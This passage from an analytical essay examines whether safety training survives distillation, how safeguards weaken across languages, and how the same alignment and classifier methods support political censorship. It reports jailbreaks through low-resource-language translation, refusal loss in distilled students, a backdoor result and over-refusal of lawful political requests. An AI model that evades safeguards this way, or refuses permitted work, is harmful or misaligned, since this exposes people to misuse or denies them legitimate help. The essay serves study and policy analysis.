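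This result may differ from the backdoor result because the teachers were changed in very different ways. A backdoor barely changes ordinary answers, while König and colleagues altered the teacher's internal activity on every prompt, which could leave traces in all its text. Ordinary safety training probably falls somewhere in between. König and colleagues tested only the loss of caution, so it isn't clear that a more careful teacher would make its student more careful.

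### Students that lose the safety they had

A student model often already refuses harmful requests before distillation, and training it on harmless data can weaken those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three assistants with two or three billion parameters each to follow harmless instructions, using larger assistants from the same families as teachers. The training loss gave equal weight to predicting reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

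Afterwards, the Llama student complied with 39.8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 12.2%. The Gemma student went from 16.0% to 51.4% in another. The damage was usually smaller when the training text left out the markers that show who is speaking in a chat. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's use of those markers, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. When the Llama student's text had the markers and the teacher's did not, the student's compliance rate was only 13.4%.

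Refusals weakened in this experiment even though the teachers had safety training and the students had access to their full probabilities, so such access doesn't guarantee that ordinary refusals will pass to the student. Harmless instructions may reveal too little about how the teacher treats harmful ones, whereas the words in the most successful backdoor trigger were very common.

Distilling reasoning can also reduce safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants, all with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. On one set of adversarial requests, the assistants had a safety score of 80%, compared with 20% for models that had learned to reason from a stronger teacher. But these distilled models were only slightly more toxic than the assistants, and under one kind of attack they leaked personal information less often,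 half the time compared with 97%.

The fall in the safety score may have several causes. Some of the distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1, which is easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek built the smallest of these from a Qwen model designed for mathematics rather than from the assistant it was compared with, so it may have rarely refused harmful requests even before distillation.

A student model can become more accurate at a sensitive task while its explanations get worse. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge when a question called for treating groups of people differently. One question was whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly answered no. After distillation, it correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A developer who checked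 only the yes-or-no answer would have seen the improvement and missed the worse explanation.

### Distilling safety on purpose

Pan and colleagues then looked for cases where the explanation had become more harmful, asked the teacher for a safer one, and trained the student on it. In a model with eight billion weights, this cut such cases by 72.6%, and the model remained much more accurate than before distillation. They seem to have measured the improvement on the same questions they repaired, so the reduction may be smaller on new questions. Still, the student did learn safer behaviour from the teacher's text once the researchers asked the teacher for it.

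*SafeSteer*, by Li, An and colleagues (2026), teaches refusals without a stronger model. The researchers, mostly from institutions in Beijing, proceeded in three steps:

1. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a steering vector for refusal. Adding this vector to a copy of the model produced a teacher that refused everything.
2. They found the 50 tokens that the vector made most likely relative to the original model.
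3. The student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moved its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

The penalty is a logit loss with student and teacher swapped, added up over the set of 50 safety tokens, F, instead of the whole vocabulary:

SafeSteer loss = Σₜ Σᵥ∈F S(v) × log[S(v) / T(v)]

Leaving the other tokens out of the penalty is meant to protect the student's general abilities, and it mostly did so in four models with three to eight billion weights. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of unsafe answers on seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while its average score on five capability tests rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.2%. Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate fell much less, from 3.75% to 3.54%.

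Each model here learned from an altered copy of itself, so nothing passed between laboratories. A rival could still use the published method on its own models without access to anyone else's, and would gain hardly any capability by doing so. Whether the method works on models hundreds of times larger is an open question.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Laboratories that distil a competitor's model seem to want something other than safety. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

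| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through companies that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, which outsiders can't check.

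The listed targets don't include refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek could easily have included it, since 150,000 exchanges were enough for Claude to answer all 106,000 prompts in R1's safety dataset. DeepSeek did have Claude grade answers against written criteria. This could pass on some of Claude's judgement about safety if the criteria covered safety, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

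Anthropic argues that models built through distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The experiments on small models broadly support this, though Anthropic published no tests of the models it was discussing. But a distilled model's developer can still add safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, for example, refused most openly harmful requests in outside tests. If the American accusations are right, their developers distil American models and then add some safety training themselves.

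The three laboratories do not seem to have answered the February accusations in public. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that sceptical commentators online pointed out that Anthropic had faced accusations over its own data collection, including a case about scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic had settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it does not affect whether safeguards survive distillation.

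Other American developers made similar claims that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract abilities from Gemini, according to Just Security. The White House made a similar accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, doubted that abilities copied this way would last as detection improved.

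In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the June accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to the state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

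On 8 September, three American agencies issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The next day, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, so the dispute is about permission. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

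### Closing the channel

American laboratories are trying to stop distillation because it transfers capability. Anthropic has built detectors for suspicious traffic, tightened its checks on new accounts and shared warning signs with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. If these measures succeed, they will also prevent Chinese laboratories from copying Claude's caution.

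This probably loses little safety at present, since the distillers mostly ask for code and reasoning. In the decision rule, the capability they gain is C. With the invented figures used so far, distillation would have to cut the rival's risk by 5% to offset a C of 0.2, and the harm from sharing a leading model's coding skill is surely greater than that. Training on millions of harmless answers may also weaken the refusals a rival's model already has, which would make the safety benefit negative.

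The channel may also be impossible to close completely. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but laboratories can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Those conversations would include some real refusals, though a buyer who wants a more compliant model can delete the refusals.

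Anthropic could instead let a Chinese laboratory submit a list of harmful requests, check the list, reject anything about coding, and return only Claude's refusals and its explanations of them. The laboratory would get the part of Claude's behaviour that it doesn't seem to be copying now. But publishing the same material as a dataset would be simpler, because this arrangement would need an exception to Anthropic's ban on access from China and the two companies would have to deal with each other directly.

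### Sharing safety data directly

Researchers already use safety data from a rival country. To find their steering vector, Li and colleagues used 160 harmful requests that Western researchers had published in 2024. They took the harmless requests for finding the safety tokens from Alpaca, a Stanford University dataset, and the 100 harmful requests for training from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public Peking University dataset that an American laboratory could use just as easily. They measured the result with several American tests, including HarmBench.

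It is harder to find a leading laboratory that says it trained on a rival country's safety data. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes the company's own safety dataset, and companies seldom publish a full list of their training data. The best example therefore comes from university research on small models, which shows that sharing is possible, but not that it has made any major product safer.

Li and colleagues needed only a few hundred short requests for distillation because an altered copy of the student model served as the teacher. With this method, the sender wouldn't have to reveal any answers from its own model. A laboratory that prefers ordinary post-training would need many more examples, with the refusals written out, ideally in Chinese as well as English.

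Such data would add almost no capability, but a company that thinks refusals annoy its customers could still ignore it. SafeSteer would at least be easier to try than a method that damages the product, because it has little effect on general ability.

A dataset of refusals also deals mainly with misuse. A state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI would want to share other examples, such as agents that report their own mistakes or stop when told to. The rival would have to mix all these examples into each new round of distillation, since the experiments on harmless tasks suggest that a student can lose its safety training while it learns something else.

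## Why safety training in English weakens in other languages

An American dataset of refusals would probably be mostly in English, but a Chinese laboratory's customers mostly write in Chinese. The dataset's value to the laboratory therefore depends on how much safety training in English changes a model's behaviour in Chinese.

Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). A model picks up most of its Swahili, for example, from ordinary text in pre-training. It learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training, from far fewer examples and perhaps none in Swahili. It may therefore understand a Swahili request for a password-stealing program well enough to write the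 program, without linking the request to the refusals it learned in English.

### One refusal mechanism for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for this link inside several open-weight models. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and calculated:

refusal direction = average internal activity on harmful requests − average internal activity on harmless requests

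A refusal direction is a steering vector, like the one SafeSteer uses. When the researchers removed the English direction from a model's activity, the model answered far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. These models seem to have one refusal mechanism that serves many languages, so strengthening it in English could help in others. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 stopped it from complying at all in most languages, and cut its compliance in Yoruba, a West African language, from 58% to 28%.

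The weakness is in what triggers refusal. In English, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activity inside the model, but the two groups overlap more in other languages. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English and 0.23 in Chinese. Poor separation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in Chinese, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 12% in Chinese.

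In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) treated recognising harm and refusing as separate steps. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful. For languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Hindi and Turkish, the probe usually identified harmful requests even when the model answered them. Ifebi and colleagues think the model refuses only when the signal along the refusal direction passes a threshold. To illustrate with invented figures, if the threshold were 1 and a request produced a signal of 1.5 in English and 0.8 in Hindi, the model would refuse it only in English.

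In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe did little better than chance in the later stages of the models' processing. More refusal examples might be enough to make a model refuse reliably in Hindi, but it probably needs to understand Yoruba better before it can refuse reliably in that language.

### From GPT-4 to current models

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful prompts into languages with little training text could get past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

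Small open-weight models still show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues gave three of them 572 harmful requests in each language, without further disguise. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
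| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Ifebi and colleagues tested 18 languages. In the five with the least training text, average compliance was nearly 80% for Llama 3.1, about 55% for Qwen2.5 and about 35% for Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. The researchers counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so some of those answers may have been harmless. Mixing languages or changing the script also weakened safeguards, including in some widely used languages.

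Leading commercial models do much better, and English is not always their safest language. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models, most of them the same few models at different randomness settings. Between 2.3% and 28.1% of answers were unsafe, depending on the configuration. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations were less safe in English than in languages with little training text. For xAI's Grok models, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explained little of this gap, since only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed it.

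To separate the possible causes, the researchers modelled the chance of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model's general robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The last term, α, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose α is 1, θ is 3, β is 1 and δ is zero. The chance of a safe answer is 88% in English, where γ and τ are zero by definition. If γ is 0.5 and τ is 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to 62%.

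Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations produced extreme values. One changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", so the prompt no longer described a crime. Native speakers found noticeable translation problems in 11% of the 945 prompts they checked, so a low score in one language may be partly due to mistranslated prompts.

### Refusals in ten languages that made models less safe

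A sender could try to close the gap by supplying refusals in many languages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They distilled OpenAI's o1-mini by training three smaller models on its replies to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages. They then tested all four models on 3,150 other prompts, including some in Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

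The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table shows the same rate for its students.

| Student | Before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe overall, though repeated runs showed that Llama's change could easily be chance. Qwen3 worsened most in the languages with the least training text, where its rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.0% to 14.1%. This was partly because it could barely write Swahili before training, when 87% of its Swahili answers were irrelevant or unreadable. After training, that share fell by about ten percentage points, and unsafe answers rose correspondingly.

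Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which may act together. About a third of the teacher's replies were "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive subject, and these may have made it harder for the students to learn what to refuse. The students may also have magnified the teacher's occasional failures, or lost earlier safety training while learning the new material.

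The evidence for boundary cases is the strongest, because training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen3 safer than they were before training. The evidence for forgetting is weaker. All the student models got worse at mathematics, which the researchers take as a sign of forgetting. But Llama and Qwen3 lost about as much mathematical ability when training made them safer, so general forgetting can't explain the loss of safety by itself.

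Student models with 12 to 14 billion weights also became less safe, but nobody has shown that the effect holds for a leading laboratory's models. The experiment with simple refusals was preliminary, and only one AI model was used to classify replies as simple. A student trained only on short refusals might also refuse too many harmless requests, which neither the jailbreak test nor the mathematics test would detect. Still, anyone who publishes multilingual refusals should probably keep them plain and train a small model on them before publication to check the effects.

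### Harms that translation misses

Even a model that refused the same requests in every language could miss dangers specific to one country. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers to write tests for ten countries. One test concerns *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent and gets it back when the lease ends.

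Suppose a tenant pays a deposit of 200 million won for a flat worth 250 million that already has a mortgage of 180 million. If the landlord defaults and the flat is sold, a lender with first claim takes 180 million, leaving 70 million for the tenant, who loses 130 million. A dishonest landlord can therefore gain a lot by hiding the mortgage, and the test checks whether a model will help hide it.

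An English dataset might include a rental scam advertising a flat that doesn't exist. Even if a model refused a perfect Korean translation of it, that would not show whether the model understands why an unmentioned mortgage matters in a *jeonse* lease. A translator has no reason to add the *jeonse* request, because the English original has nothing like it.

Translation can also make a safety test treat a harmless request as harmful. In a multilingual safety test by several governments, one prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The evaluator judged answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model would have been right to help.

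Culture also affects behaviour other than refusal. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 finding that Claude was more reassuring in Hindi and more critical in Russian and English. In Indonesian, it tended to carry out a task without mentioning its uncertainty. For someone supervising an AI agent, that could matter more than a missed refusal, because they may rely on the agent to admit when it is unsure.

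### Chinese models in Chinese and English

Chinese laboratories have plenty of Chinese text and must satisfy Chinese regulators, so their models might be safer in Chinese than in English. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* tested DeepSeek's early 2025 models in both languages and found them safer in Chinese. It used categories from a Chinese standard, including a political one. The table averages the published rates of unsafe answers across the four categories the study scored.

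| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% |

The study reports an average gap of 21.7 percentage points, but nearly all of it comes from R1, whose reasoning training probably caused most of its loss of safety in English. With jailbreaks, failure rates were nearly equal in the two languages. R1 failed 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English.

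DeepSeek's own results are less alarming. The company translated its safety questions into 50 languages, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 without its filter had an average safety score of 74.2% and scored at least 60% in every language. The filter raised the average to 85.9%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. A filter can therefore protect a service's users in many languages.

Other Chinese models don't follow the same pattern, so training on plenty of Chinese text does not guarantee safe behaviour in Chinese. Qwen2.5 complied with more harmful requests in Chinese than in English. Its much larger successor, Qwen3.5, was safest on Choi and colleagues' American prompts, where attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 29.1% for South Korea and 40.4% for the United Arab Emirates. These rates are higher than ordinary users would see because the researchers chose prompts that had already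 worked on other models. The state-owned telecoms company China Unicom also found safety deficiencies in DeepSeek's models in Chinese, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

The gap is larger and more consistent in languages that neither country's models cover well. Llama and Qwen both fail badly in Yoruba, so a developer in Nigeria gets weak protection from either.

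The language gap reduces *s*, the fraction by which a shared method cuts the rival's risk. Suppose the method cuts risk by 25% in English but only 15% in Chinese. With the same invented figures as before, the sharing country's best-case net gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the rise in deployment needed to cancel the safety benefit falls from 33% to 18%. If the rival had tested the method only in English, it might expand its deployment as though the method cut risk by the full 25%.

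### Training and testing in more languages

The most direct remedy is to collect safety examples from native speakers. China Unicom ran Chinese-language tests on smaller models distilled from R1, gave the models further safety training and released the results openly. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the training made them significantly safer without notably weakening their reasoning. An American company that builds on R1 could use these models, or ask China Unicom how it made them.

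Native data is much harder to collect for dangerous subjects. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test about biological weapons needs people who know both the biology and the language, and that every extra translator or translation service can leak sensitive details.

Developers can also include more languages in RLHF, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this helps widely used languages more than others. Developers may therefore need to improve pre-training in the weaker languages first.

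Local red teams can find problems that developers don't know to look for. In a challenge organised by Singapore's technology regulator, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. This approach works better for testing bias than for testing whether models help with weapons, because ordinary speakers can recognise an insult but can't tell whether a laboratory procedure would work.

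The best template for cooperation between governments is the exercise that included the *Waste Land* prompt. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain, Kenya and elsewhere translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Safety in other languages was mostly within 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

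Human reviewers who checked an AI judge's grades disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese and 10.6% in Mandarin. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A country that relied on an automatic judge could easily overestimate how safe a rival's model was. Most languages had few human reviewers, though, and most results came from a single run.

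Neither China nor the United States was among the participants, although Mandarin was one of the languages. The two countries could run a smaller version in which Chinese experts write and grade the Chinese questions, American experts do the same in English, and each side tests the other's open-weight models. They could start with fraud and privacy, where the questions reveal little that would help an attacker. They could exchange both the scores and the answers their graders disagreed about.

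## The same methods used for censorship

If Chinese experts wrote the Chinese half of such an exercise, they would probably include political questions, because Chinese regulators class some political speech as a harm. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for that speech with the same methods used to make it refuse requests for help with weapons. Most alignment methods train a model to follow whatever labels, ratings or written rules the developer supplies, and the methods work equally well no matter who wrote those rules or provided those labels and ratings. A country that shares such a method to prevent accidents may therefore also help its rival censor.

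### One classifier, two policies

Guard classifiers, which label text under a written policy, are the clearest example. Suppose a company wants one that blocks weapons advice. It could roughly follow the recipe in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*:

1. Break the policy into narrow topics and write a few sample prompts for each.
2. Have a language model write many more, using keywords such as "TNT".
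3. Pair forbidden prompts with harmless ones of the same form. "How to make a bomb" goes with "How to make a cake", so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the word "make".
4. Have several models vote on the labels, and check their votes against a sample that people have labelled.
5. Train the classifier on the labelled prompts.

A ministry that wants to block criticism of the government can follow the same five steps.

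| | Weapons policy | Criticism policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Block advice on making weapons | Block criticism of the government |
| Keywords | Bomb, TNT | Minister, corruption |
| Labelled forbidden | "How to make a bomb" | "Write a leaflet saying the housing minister has failed" |
| Labelled allowed | "How to make a cake" | "Write a leaflet saying the housing minister has succeeded" |
| Starting model, training procedure, blocking software | Unchanged | Unchanged |

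Let q be the probability that the classifier assigns to "forbidden". Whatever the reason for the label, the training penalty is −log q if the label is "forbidden" and −log(1 − q) if it is "allowed". Suppose q is 10% for the leaflet attacking the minister. Under the weapons policy the leaflet is allowed, so the penalty is 0.11. Under the criticism policy the leaflet is forbidden, so the penalty is 2.30, and training raises q until the classifier blocks the leaflet.

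A classifier of this kind learns the policy from examples, not from its written text, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Changing the policy therefore means collecting new examples and retraining. OpenAI's own classifier takes any written policy as input, so it doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. The ministry might still prefer a classifier trained on examples, because OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

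Alibaba's Qwen3Guard already screens for both weapons advice and "Politically Sensitive Topics." Its policy defines the political category as only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information that could deceive the public or harm society. But *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwanese users, found that the strict version of Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of what the war in Ukraine meant for relations with China. That prompt doesn't fit the written definition, so the classifier probably learned a broader rule from its training examples than the one Alibaba published.

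A company can use RLHF for censorship just as easily. Suppose a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and raters compare an answer that describes the killing of protesters with one that changes the subject. If the raters prefer the first, the reward model learns to score frank answers higher. The company can instead tell its raters to prefer the second, and the same training produces a model that changes the subject.

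### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the rules also forbid content that incites subversion of the state, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before launch. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can fine or close companies that break the rules.

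Companies have to file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 435 applications through a simpler procedure for products built on an already filed model.

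A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 describes the testing in detail. The standard, translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes subversion and separatism alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None of the 31 entries specifically mentions biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

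The standard's recommended tests include:

- a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly
- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of 95% or more
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, with a refusal rate of 5% or less

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A model that refuses every political question would therefore fail, so developers need acceptable answers as well as refusals.

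The standard also requires at least 90% of a model's output to be free of the listed risks before anything else processes it. A company therefore can't comply with a filter alone and has to train the model itself to meet the requirement. If it later releases the weights, they will include the effects of this political training.

DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax helped draft the standard. Under it, developers should also check their models for backdoors and reassess them after major updates. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

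The CAC enforces the rules through campaigns. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign had removed more than 5.6 million items by September 2026, and that services including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and outputs. The campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children. The CAC was more explicit about politics in 2025, when it praised two companies for improving models that block "politically sensitive and pornographic content", according to Pan and Xu.

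### How much Chinese models censor

In a peer-reviewed study in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

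Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Censored training data could explain part of the difference, since a model can't discuss events missing from the text it learned from. Pan and Xu expected this to affect Chinese prompts most. The Chinese models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Interim Measures, refused least. These findings fit deliberate compliance with the rules, though Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause.

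CAISI found a much bigger effect of language when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It asked politically sensitive questions and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. That share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested, but 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A foreign customer who tested the model only in English could easily have concluded that it was hardly censored.

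Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models would help with lawful, peaceful political activity rather than just answer questions. They wrote 216 requests in matched sets, changing only the place names and the word for the government, so the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Half the requests involved organising other people, and half only expressed an opinion. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

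| Request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

General caution can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that could lead to collective action but often left harsh criticism up.

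When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries shrank to about 20 points. This was partly because the models more often avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. A test that counts only refusals would therefore underestimate censorship in Chinese.

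In exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, users asked Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at the company. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned subjects, an inference that makes sense under a standard that penalises too many refusals. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used an American model to produce training data for censorship without anyone sharing a safety method.

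### Political refusals elsewhere

Models from other countries also show political patterns. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). Some of those refusals may not have been censorship, because the study sometimes counted a model as refusing when it said it didn't recognise a politician.

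The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten commercial models, eight of them American. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about places that punish political criticism, such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about freer places. The board sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

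Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% about the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 30% and 4%. GPT-5.2 refused requests about the two groups at almost the same rate, and two models refused no requests.

The board couldn't determine the cause, and its results don't show that a government ordered the refusals. Safety training may have led models to avoid requests that could get users into trouble. Claude Opus 4, for example, objected that a flyer could put people at risk. Ordinary filters can also block political subjects by accident. In 2025, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged sensitive Chinese topics more than any other category, usually for "violence", according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

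The evidence of state control is therefore much stronger for China than for Russia. Written rules, official tests and model behaviour all indicate it in China, while the evidence for Russia is mainly refusal rates.

### How much sharing would add

RAND correctly warns that RLHF can teach Party ideology, but Chinese companies already have the method. They also have classifiers with political categories, large keyword libraries and years of practice. In 2023, BaiChuan refused most of Pan and Xu's questions. Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules were mainly meant to stop the technology from disrupting existing information controls. The registration and testing system built for censorship can evidently serve safety too, as Chinese regulators have since used it to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin setting safeguards for agents.

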